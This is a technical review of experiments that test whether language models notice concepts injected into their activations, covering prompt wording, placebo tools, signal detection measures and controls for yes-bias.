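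Laubrock tested small models on judging who wrote a text, not on detecting injections. If the stated rate has the same effect on injection detection, a researcher who tells the model that 80% of trials contain an injection, instead of 50%, will record more hits and more false positives even though the model is no better at detection. The effect could be large, because the models that detect injections without extra help are post-trained.

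Macar and colleagues' skeptical prompt is the closest existing test with injections. They told the models that the injection rate was 20% when it was 50%, and asked them to be conservative. The models still detected a moderate share of injections, so the original hit rate did not depend entirely on a generous stated rate. But the prompt changed both the stated rate and the instructions, and false positives could not fall because they were already at zero. Stating a rate of 80% would be more informative. If a model still gave no false positives, we could be more confident that it was not relying on a cautious prompt.

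### Explaining how a model could notice

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background reading. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the vector, asked about the injection, and began the model's reply with "The answer is". They report the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next word, averaged over nine concepts and expressed as a percentage. This lets them measure rates far too low to count in ordinary trials.

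The four descriptions were:

- a correct one, that the researcher injects concepts into the model's activations;
- an incorrect one, that the researcher has fine-tuned the model's weights toward a concept;
- a vague one, that the researcher can make a concept "more salient" by some undisclosed method;
- a poetic one, about concepts that echo and linger.

The model received either no background reading or one of five documents. The document about AI introspection begins by rejecting the idea that language models cannot introspect. It then explains how later tokens can draw on stored results from earlier ones, and ends with the summary of Lindsey's paper. It therefore gives the model encouragement, as well as a mechanism and a precedent for introspection.

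The other documents help separate these factors. A cheerful text about gardening matched the tone, and a history of introspection in human psychology matched the topic. The remaining two were filler text in mock Latin and a poetic essay about what captures our attention.

With the correct description, the introspection document raised hits from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

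The low false positive rate is more impressive given that the prompt suggested an injection on every trial. The correct description first says that half of the trials are controls, but then states that a concept "has been injected into this message", which is untrue on no-injection trials. This contradiction could also have confused the model, and a cleaner prompt would say only that a concept may have been injected.

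Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared all 24 prompts on accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials. Guessing gives 50%. With the correct description, the introspection document produced 70%, while no other document produced more than 57%. Neither a cheerful tone nor the topic of introspection was enough on its own to raise accuracy that far.

A false explanation also worked. When the researchers told the model that they had changed its weights, the introspection document raised accuracy to 84%, more than with the correct description. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model cannot tell what kind of intervention took place. A "yes" to a question about injected thoughts is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognized the intervention as an injection.

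The vague description, which asked the model whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", did well even with no document, reaching 68%, and reached 84% with the mock Latin. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the vague wording may avoid triggering a trained habit of denying internal states, or that reporting what stands out may come more naturally to models than reporting what someone did to them. They tested neither idea. They also point out that the injected concept might just be more active, which would justify a yes even if the model didn't recognize that someone had interfered.

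Text that the model reads before the trial can also create false positives. The poetic essay encourages the reader to trust impressions, saying that whatever stands out "deserves your trust", but none of it is about injected thoughts. When the model was given this essay and the correct description, the probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered it.

Results from larger models make it hard to recommend any one document. The table shows accuracy with the correct description.

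| Model | No document | Introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B did well without a document. With the introspection document, its false positive rate rose to 97% and its accuracy was 37.9%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so the model said yes on most trials of both kinds, and more often when there was no injection. The same document had left false positives below 1% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

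Almost any document helped Qwen2.5-72B. With the correct description, its accuracy was at least 79% for every document, including the mock Latin and the gardening text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found only weak detection when they gave the model nothing to read. A null result with one prompt can be due to that prompt, which may explain why Singh and colleagues did not replicate the effect in this model with their own setup.

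*The introspection gap*, a post on a researcher's blog, describes a similar experience. Changing one prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter model's net detection score from 20% to 39%, almost level with a 14-billion-parameter model that had seemed far better. Each model had its own best prompt, and a change that helped one could ruin another's performance. Refusals also complicated the comparison. The larger model refused to answer 44% of the time, and its score was −48.8% before the researcher removed those refusals. Researchers have to decide beforehand how to count refusals, as they do with garbled answers.

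### Changing who answers

Chat models normally receive a conversation in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Macar and colleagues tested Gemma3-27B in this format and five others, again with identical injections.

Three of the changes lowered the hit rate but left it clearly above zero, with no false positives. These were presenting the same dialogue as plain text, removing the speaker labels, and reversing the roles so that the "user" had to detect the injection. The model can therefore detect injections without answering as the assistant, though it detects them best in that role.

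The other two formats led the model to invent detections. One was a third-person account in which a researcher named Alice tests an AI named Bob. For the other, Macar and colleagues asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. A story about an AI examining its internal state is more interesting if the AI finds something, and a model trained on a lot of fiction will write accordingly. Such a report may continue the story well but is useless as a measurement.

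These results also help to interpret the many false positives from the base version of Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues gave it the dialogue as plain text, which a base model continues much as it would continue a story. The format alone cannot explain the false positives, because the post-trained model gave none in a very similar plain-text format. Post-training must also have changed how the model treats such a transcript.

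### A tool that does nothing

A suggestion can also reach a model through the description of a tool. Models working as agents can call small programs after reading a short description of what each one does. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) used such a description to create the equivalent of a placebo pill.

He had four leading models of late 2025 submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt and demanded something new each time. With every tool call, each model also had to describe its state in a few words and rate how unpleasant that state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

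The models could also call a tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and returned the model to a neutral state. It was described as being for moments of "elevated processing strain", but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control sessions, the models had a tool that reported that all systems were running normally. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called a tool with its rating at the next call.

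| Model | Placebo tool | Neutral tool | Placebo tool, with instruction to ignore its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | Too few uses to judge |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the placebo tool, although the task was just as hopeless. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from "stuck" and a rating of 6 to "ready to continue" and a rating of 4. GPT-5.1 had less room to improve because its ratings averaged only about 2 when it called the tool.

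The models decided when to use the tool, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. If a model calls it when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will tend to be lower anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool. But only the placebo was described as a tool to use when they noticed strain, so they may have called it at worse moments than the neutral tool.

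The change in ratings over whole sessions is better evidence. Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points from the first ten calls to the late part of a control session, but by only 1.26 when the placebo was available. The other three models differed in the same direction, though Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly. A researcher could settle the matter by triggering the tool at random moments instead of letting the model choose when to use it.

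Szeider also tested which words produced the effect. When he kept the soothing description and made the tool's reply plainer, the ratings fell by 1.29 points, about as much as before. When he kept the soothing reply and made the description plainer, the effect disappeared in GPT-5.1 and shrank in Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The plainer description still offered "a fresh start", so this condition also contained some suggestion.

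Warning a model about a suggestion does not reliably remove its effect. In a further condition, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat the talk of strain and baselines as cosmetic. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell. Gemini's figure was −2.41 with each session weighted equally, and −1.71 as a simple average over all uses. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether.

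Szeider compares this to a patient whose pain eases after a sugar pill. The tool's description might likewise change something inside the model, which the model then reports accurately, or it might change only the report. His data can't distinguish these possibilities, but either way the ratings do not track how the task is going.

Nobody injected a concept in these experiments, so they don't show that Lindsey's results come from suggestion, but they do show that the form of the answer matters. When asked whether they detect an injected thought, post-trained models usually answer "no" by default, whereas a seven-point scale has no default answer. The wording may therefore change a model's ratings of how strongly it feels an injection, even if the model never gives a false yes.

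### Matching the wording to the purpose

Lindsey's prompt is the best-tested starting point for measuring how often a model detects an injection. It produced no false positives in the Claude production models, Gemma3-27B or Qwen3-235B. Inviting the model to name any concept if it detects nothing has little downside and makes it less likely to claim a detection as a pretext for naming the injected concept. In the main experiment, the stated injection rate should match the real one. The researcher can then raise the stated rate in a separate test to see whether false positives appear.

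An introspection document can reveal an ability that a model denies by default, so it is useful for testing what the model can do. The result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, where nobody gives it such a document. It is best to avoid stories and descriptions that fit normal processing, such as "strong associations".

Researchers have to measure the false positive rate with the same wording they use in the injection trials. If the poetic essay produced the lowest accuracy that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report for the correct description (42%), the model said "yes" in about 31% of trials with an injection. That is a failure, because with the same essay it said "yes" in 47% of trials without an injection. Compared with the 0.2% false positive rate from the prompt without a document, the 31% would look like a clear success.

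Picking the best of many prompts creates a further problem because the wording affects the false positive rate as well as the hit rate, whereas the choice of layer and strength affects only the hit rate. The prompt with the biggest gap between the two rates may have had a high hit rate and a low false positive rate partly by luck. Testing it on new concepts corrects only the hit rate. Correcting the false positive rate requires new no-injection trials too, and these should vary details that ought not to matter, such as the trial number, to catch oddities like the apples that Gemma3-27B reported on "Trial 30".

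## Turning hits and false positives into a measure of detection

When a researcher rewords a question, the hit rate and the false positive rate often rise together. The model may have become better at telling injection trials from no-injection trials, or it may just answer yes more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these possibilities. It uses the two rates to calculate sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the model tells the trials apart, and the criterion, c, which reflects how readily it answers yes.

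### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose that on each trial a patient has some amount of evidence that the current was on, such as the strength of a tingle. Sham trials produce some evidence too, because people have itches and other sensations without any current. Over many sham trials, the amounts of evidence form a bell curve. Real trials form a second curve, which lies further to the right if the current has an effect. The patient says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the curves overlap, a strong itch on a sham trial can cause a false positive, and a weak tingle on a real trial can cause a miss.

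Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (a measure of a bell curve's width). We can't observe the curves directly, but if they are equally wide, we can calculate the distance from the hit rate and the false positive rate.

The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its center, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the center, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets include this function.

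Put the center of the sham curve at 0 and the threshold at t. The false positive rate, F, is the share of the sham curve above t, so z(F) = −t. The center of the other curve is at d′, so the hit rate, H, gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, t − d′/2, which works out as

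c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the subject is cautious, and a negative c means that they say yes readily.

For example, a patient with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion reports an effect on 69% of real trials and 31% of shams. If the examiner asks the patient to report only definite effects, the rates might fall to 31% and 7%. If the examiner asks the patient to report anything at all, they might rise to 93% and 69%. The hit rate is three times as high with the second instruction as with the first, but d′ is 1 in all three cases.

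A subject who always says yes has a hit rate of 100% but no sensitivity, because the false positive rate is also 100%. The formula for d′ can't be applied directly to these rates, since z(100%) is infinite. But if a subject says yes on 99% of both kinds of trial, both values of z are 2.33, so their difference, d′, is 0.

### Applying the formulas to published results

| Model and condition | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
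|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Gemma3-27B, base version | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.23 to 0.20 |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, introspection document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, introspection document | 73% | 97% | −1.27 | −1.25 |

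In the first row, from Lindsey, z(42%) is −0.20 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.64. If each rate comes from 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.1 to 1.2, so the model's sensitivity could be close to zero.

The base version of Gemma3-27B gives many false positives because it has no sensitivity. Its criterion is even slightly cautious, since it answers "no" more often than "yes".

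Removing the refusal direction from the post-trained Gemma clearly shifted its criterion, but the effect on its sensitivity is less clear. At the same injection strength, the unaltered model had a hit rate of 10.8% and no false positives. Its sensitivity can't be calculated from these rates because z(0%) is minus infinity. The two versions would be equally sensitive if the unaltered model's true false positive rate were about 0.12%, or 1 in 860. Removing refusal improved sensitivity if the true rate is higher than that, and reduced it if the rate is lower. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the result as an increase in true detection, which is correct for the hit rate but not established for sensitivity.

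The introspection document, in contrast, seems to have made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more sensitive as well as less cautious. If it had only lowered the criterion, a hit rate of 39.9% would have come with a false positive rate of about 35%, but the actual rate was 0.8%.

The values for Qwen and Llama are only illustrations, because the percentages in *Latent Introspection* are average probabilities, not counts of answers. An average near 40% could mean that the probability was about 40% for every concept, or that it was near 100% for some and near zero for the rest. The paper also uses "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, as doctors do when describing medical tests.

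Llama's d′ is negative because its rate of yes answers was higher without an injection than with one. A general tendency to answer yes cannot explain this. Laubrock points out, in his study of how models judge who wrote a text, that sensitivity below chance means the evidence for yes tends to be stronger when the correct answer is no.

Simpler measures can mislead. Subtracting the false positive rate from the hit rate gives 22 points for a hit rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 20%, and also for rates of 22.5% and 0.5%, but d′ is 0.64 in the first case and 1.82 in the second. Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on the subject's criterion. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was right about 70% of the time with the introspection document, while a subject with the same d′ and a neutral criterion would be right about 86% of the time.

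In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to use a tool. Two small models had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, when examples that needed the tool and examples that didn't were given equal weight. One model rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Their accuracy doesn't show that the first needs to use the tool more often and the second less often.

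### When there are no false positives

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials with no false positives and about 10% after 30.

A few errors in a long series can be better evidence than none in a short one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted 3 false positives in 972 trials on Gemma-3-27B, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.9%. The top of that range is well below the 3% that Lindsey's 100 clean trials allow. For the 11 false positives in 159 sham trials that Fox and Parvizi found, the interval is about 4% to 12%. (Both intervals use the Wilson method, which works better near zero than the usual plus-or-minus formula.)

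To calculate d′ when the false positive rate is zero, a researcher first has to replace the zero with a small number. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, describes a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials. Zero yes answers in 100 trials becomes 0.5 in 101, or about 0.5%. The same correction applies to the hit rate.

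The corrected d′ depends heavily on how many trials the researcher ran. The table assumes a hit rate of 40% and no false positives.

| No-injection trials | Corrected false positive rate | d′ from the corrected rate | d′ if the true rate is at its upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.0 | 2.5 |

With only 30 clean trials, as Lederman and Mahowald had for Qwen3-235B, the last column is the safer figure. It shows how sensitive the model must be even if, by chance, the no-injection trials produced fewer false positives than they usually would.

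Perfect scores have the same problem. Ferrara trained a model to report internal changes, and it made no errors. He reports a d′ of 5.15 for it, which is the value we get by assuming half an error in each set of 100 trials. If the model had been perfect on 1,000 trials of each kind, the same method would have given 6.58.

The correction can even make a model appear sensitive when it is not. If a model answers yes on all of 1,000 injection trials and all of 30 no-injection trials, the corrected rates are 99.95% and 98.4%, which give a d′ of 1.15. Running equal numbers of injection and no-injection trials avoids this.

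### Three ways to misread the counts

The 3/n rule applies only to the kind of trial the researcher ran. If the model's answers involve no randomness, a hundred repeats of one fixed prompt count as one observation. If 1 wording in 20 reliably causes false reports, as "Trial 30" did in Gemma3-27B, a researcher who uses only one wording has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however many times they repeat it. Thirty different wordings, used once each, would have a 79% chance of including at least one that causes false reports.

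A second mistake is to use the rate at which a model both detects an injection and correctly names the concept as the hit rate, which makes the model look worse at detection than it is. For Gemma with refusal removed, that rate was 24.1%, which gives a d′ of 0.75 instead of 1.81. A researcher who wants to include naming can assign a random concept to each no-injection trial and count a false positive only when the model says yes and names that concept.

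The usual formulas also assume that trials are independent, but trials from one patient or one concept tend to resemble each other. If some of Fox and Parvizi's patients were much more suggestible than others, the interval of 4% to 12% is too narrow.

Hit rates vary widely between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma3-27B detected fairly often, with an average hit rate of 66.1%, and 258 that it usually missed, with an average of 8.8%. If a researcher ran 500 trials with a different concept each time, the overall hit rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the researcher instead tested five concepts 100 times each, the margin would be about 25 points, because the result would depend mostly on which five they picked.

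One remedy is to resample whole groups. The researcher draws patients or concepts at random from the data, allowing repeats, recalculates d′ from all of their trials, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Laubrock did this with groups of related texts, and Ferrara with pairs of trials on the same item. The method fails when there are no errors, because every resample gives the same value. Ferrara's interval for his perfect model was a single point, so he relied on the 3% limit instead.

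### Graded answers and equivalence tests

A yes-or-no answer does not show how strong the evidence was. If the subject also gives a confidence rating, or the researcher can read the probability that a model assigns to "yes", each trial has a score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen injection trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen no-injection trial, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect.

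For example, suppose three injection trials score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three no-injection trials score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. There are nine possible pairs. The injection trial scores higher in seven and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. This calculation doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming that the scores are normally distributed. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC converts to sensitivity as d′ = √2 × z(AUROC).

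A model's confidence ratings can differ between intervention and sham trials even when its answers are the same. In Ferrara's test of eight open models, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on all 94 intervention trials and all 96 shams that he could score, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 on the intervention trials and 0.86 on the shams. The AUROC of those ratings was 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.53. This was the largest of eight such results, so chance may have contributed.

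When a study finds no significant effect, the effect may be absent or the study may have been too small to detect it. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether they can rule out effects above a chosen size. They set a range around zero, then test whether the true effect is below the upper limit and, separately, whether it is above the lower limit. If both tests are significant, they can conclude that any effect lies within that range.

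In Ferrara's largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs on two models, the AUROC for the models' yes-or-no reports was 0.5007. At the 5% level, he could rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.11 percentage points, the smallest margin his data supported.

That limit does not rule out detection, because the AUROC for yes-or-no answers is ½(1 + H − F), which stays near 0.5 whenever a model gives almost the same answer every time. A hit rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1% give an AUROC of 0.5045 but a d′ of 0.76. Ferrara's test therefore shows that the interventions hardly changed what the models said, but it leaves open whether the models had evidence that rarely reached the threshold. The limit also covers only random error, and d′ went from 0.004 to −0.122 when Ferrara counted unreadable answers as showing no evidence of a change instead of leaving them out.

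Equivalence tests can also help check whether an intervention has changed only the criterion. Dong and colleagues trained four models to use tools more readily and found no significant change in sensitivity in any of them. An equivalence test confirmed that any change was small in two models, but was inconclusive for the other two.

### How well the theory fits language models

Laubrock's experiment with stated rates fits the theory fairly well. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% changed c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14.

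Other changes also affect sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) asked three small models trivia questions and measured how well the probability each model assigned to its answers separated right answers from wrong ones. Telling the two chat models to be cautious barely moved the criterion, but made them refuse about a tenth of the questions and lowered their sensitivity. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changed both the criterion and the AUROC. Researchers should therefore use the same temperature in all the conditions they compare.

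Cacioli also found that the curve for right answers was wider, with evidence roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as the evidence for wrong ones. In concept injection, the curve for injection trials is likely to be wider too, because a model detects some concepts nearly every time and others almost never, while no-injection trials differ much less from each other.

When the two curves differ in width, d′ depends on the threshold. Suppose the injection curve is 1.67 times as wide as the other curve and its center is higher by 1.5 of the other curve's standard deviations. With a low threshold, the model has a hit rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 31%, so d′ is 1.1. With a high threshold, the rates are 38% and 2.3%, and d′ is 1.7, although only the threshold has changed. A model that almost never gives false positives can therefore seem more sensitive than an equally good one that answers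 yes more readily. Comparing AUROCs calculated from graded scores avoids this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that an injection can move the threshold. Dong and colleagues did this deliberately, with a steering vector made from a model's own yes and no answers. In one 24-billion-parameter model, the vector moved the threshold, c, from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised tool use from 37% to 55% of cases. Sensitivity, d′, stayed roughly the same, partly because they considered only injection strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

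A concept vector might have the same effect by accident, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found in small models. Suppose a model cannot detect injections at all and has a false positive rate of 7%. If the vector lowers its threshold by one standard deviation, the model will say yes on 31% of injection trials, and the formula will give a d′ of 1. This result is wrong because the formula assumes the same threshold on both kinds of trial.

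## Testing whether an injection makes the model say yes to anything

No-injection trials cannot show whether the steering vector biases the model toward answering yes, because any such bias is present only when the vector is. To detect it, the researcher has to inject the same vector and ask a different question.

### Unrelated questions

Lindsey injected his concept vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 while asking yes-or-no questions that were unrelated to injected thoughts and that the model normally answers with "no". The share of yes answers did not rise. The model's answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he had used in the main experiment. The vectors clearly had some effect, since the model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased.

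Lederman and Mahowald repeated this control on two large open models with 20 questions, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" For each model, they used the ten concepts it had detected most often. This makes the test stricter, because a vector that produces yes answers to everything should be among those ten. They ran 750 injection trials per question across different layers and strengths.

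The models said yes less than 1% of the time on most questions that they normally answered with "no". Each model had one large exception. Qwen3-235B claimed a special interest in fruits on 22.7% of trials, and Llama 3.1 405B said that snakes have eyelids on 11.2%. The fruit answers may be related to Qwen's habit of guessing "apple". Many people get the snake question wrong, so Llama may have been less sure of its "no" to begin with.

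### Why counting answers can miss a bias

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" sets the odds between them. At a difference of 0 the two are equally likely. At −3 the odds of "yes" are about 1 to 20, and at −10 they are about 1 to 22,000. (The odds are e raised to the power of the difference.)

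Suppose an injection adds 3 to this difference on every question. If the difference starts at −3, the chance of "yes" goes from 5% to 50%. If it starts at −10, the chance goes from 0.005% to 0.09%, and a researcher who counts answers will almost certainly see no change. If the difference starts much lower for questions about penguins than for questions about the model's own thoughts, a control like Lindsey's could therefore miss a bias large enough to produce every hit.

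The solution is to compare the logits for "yes" and "no" directly. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting the Disturbance* with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude. They injected a vector into the tokens of one sentence in the prompt and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit was −3.96. With an injection at strength 5 in the first layer, the difference averaged −0.77, a rise of 3.19.

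They then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" There the difference rose by 3.22. The part of the rise that is specific to the question about injected thoughts is therefore

3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03

The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 24 on one question and 25 on the other, so a general shift toward "yes" accounts for the whole effect. Without this control, the model would have seemed very good at detecting injections, because it was right 97.3% of the time at this setting when Hahami and colleagues counted any shift toward "yes" from its usual preference for "no" as a detection. Yet a difference of −0.77 still favors "no", so the model would have denied most of these injections if it had been allowed to answer freely.

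Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a later paper from the same group, reports a remaining signal of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. Both papers use the same model and the same 40 combinations, so they count as one result on one small model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites some support from elsewhere: Victor Godet found that injections in Mistral-22B raised "yes" about equally for the injected-thought question and for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

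From layer 8 onward, the injections instead pushed Llama slightly toward "no". They lowered the yes-minus-no difference by up to about 0.4 on average, again equally for both kinds of question.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that their result could differ from Lindsey's either because detection appears only in larger models or because the usual test is too weak to find it in small ones. The comparison is also uneven, because for his control Lindsey reports how often Claude said yes, not how its logits changed.

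Lederman and Mahowald examined the odds of "yes" in their two large models. On the unrelated questions, injections left these odds at or below their normal level in most layers. On the injected-thought question, the odds rose well above normal even when the model then denied the injection. A general push toward "yes" would have raised the odds on both kinds of question, so these models do not seem to share Llama 3.1 8B's fault.

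### Questions the model is unsure about

Bias is easier to detect when a model is already close to saying yes than when it is certain of its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B four groups of control questions, ranging from obvious to debatable. The table shows the largest change in the probability of "yes" when they injected a concept, using the correct description of the experiment.

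| Question | Example | "Yes" without injection | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly no | Is Australia larger than Asia? | About 0% | Under 0.2 points |
| Clearly yes | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Under 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 points |
| Often answered wrongly | Do most spiders have six legs? | Unreliable | 25.8 points |
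| Injected thought | Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.8% | 39.1 points |

The last row is for the prompt with the document about AI introspection. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 logits. If the injection had pushed every question toward "yes" by that much, the pineapple question would have gone from 50% to about 99%, but it moved by at most 8 percentage points. The calculation is rough because the published percentages are averages, but a uniform push toward "yes" cannot explain a gap this wide.

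The result for questions that people often get wrong is more worrying. A vector for "cats" or "fear" contains no information about how many legs spiders have, yet injections like these shifted the answers by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the injected-thought question. A 20-point rise on the injected-thought question would therefore be weak evidence of introspection without such questions for comparison. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty, and they accept that their controls cannot definitively establish introspection.

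The same controls also kept them from overclaiming in another experiment. They made a steering vector from the difference between the model and a version of it whose fine-tuning had made it misbehave broadly. Injecting this vector raised "yes" by 2.0 points on average on the injected-thought question, but by 16.6 points on the questions with no agreed answer, so they did not interpret the result as detection.

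### Absurd questions inside the injection prompt

A plain question about geography lacks the setup of the real test, in which a researcher has just told the model that he can tamper with its mind and will do so on half of the trials. An injection might make the model accept strange claims in that setting without affecting what it knows about Australia.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the setting but changed the claim. In one version, they told the model that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on 50% of trials, and that they wanted to test how well it could detect when he was doing so. They then asked, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" In four other versions, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model visual images, hands it could feel, a sense of touch, or a view of the researcher's face through a camera.

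Without an injection, Qwen3-235B always answered "no" to the cow question. With an injection in layer 30 at strength 6, it said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers and claimed to feel its hands 29% of the time. Its detection rate on the real question averaged 53.9% in that layer. The rates for images, touch and the researcher's face were also below the detection rate in the layers tested.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that injections make the model more willing to affirm unusual claims, but that at these settings its reports of injected thoughts go beyond this. The size of the correction is still considerable. If we take the detection rate as 53.9% and use the corrected false positive rate from their 30 clean trials, d′ is about 2.2. If we use the cow answers as the false positive rate instead, d′ falls to about 1.1, and with the hands answers it falls to about 0.65. (This is only approximate,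 because the 53.9% is an average over five strengths.)

The cow question probably gives the better estimate of yes-bias, because a change in the model's own state is no evidence about a cow. A model that has read that the researcher may give it hands, and then notices a change in its state, could reasonably attribute the change to being given hands. It would have the cause wrong, but it would still have detected a real change.

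They also showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. The model had no evidence either way, but it often said yes when it was under injection itself. For injections in many layers, it said yes about the other model as often as about itself, which makes its reports about itself in those layers almost worthless. In layers 20 to 35, at strengths 5 and 6, it said yes much more often about itself than about the other model.

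In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. The transcript made the prompt much longer, and when they asked the model about itself with an equally long prompt, the model also reported few injections in the early layers. With a short prompt about a second model called "Chat", the model said yes much more often, though in many cases still less often than when asked about itself.

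### Questions without a yes

A researcher can also avoid the problem by asking a question that can't be answered yes or no. In a forced-choice test, the subject has to pick one of several options, and a tendency to say yes doesn't favor any of them.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a numbered list of ten sentences, injected a vector into the tokens of one of them, and had the model complete the line "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE". They then moved the injection to each other sentence in turn without changing the text. A model that always chose sentence 3, or always chose the sentence about a squirrel, would be right exactly 10% of the time.

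In a second test, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for either sentence would cancel out. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports similar tests on six models. The table gives each model's best accuracy across all layers and strengths tested.

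| Test | Model | Best accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 sentences? | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 10% |
| Which of 5 sentences? | Llama 1B | 20% or less | 20% |
| Which of 5 sentences? | Llama 3B | About 65% | 20% |
| Which of 5 sentences? | Llama 8B | About 88% | 20% |
| Which of 2 is stronger? | Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 50% |
| Which of 2 is stronger? | Gemma 4 2B | About 85% | 50% |
| Which of 2 is stronger? | Gemma 4 4B | About 90% | 50% |
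| Which of 2 is stronger? | Gemma 4 26B | About 95% | 50% |

The same 8-billion-parameter model that showed no detection on the yes-or-no question could usually identify where the injection was. It also compared two injection strengths more accurately when they were further apart. At its best layer, it was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and less often for 3 and 5.

Choosing the best setting cannot account for these results. Hahami and colleagues tried 77 combinations of layer and strength in the ten-sentence test, with 500 predictions at each. A model that only guessed would score around 13% at its best setting. But scores at the best setting are far from typical. In the fine-tuning paper, Llama 8B averaged 16.8% over all settings with ten sentences. It averaged 44.1% when comparing strengths, slightly worse than guessing.

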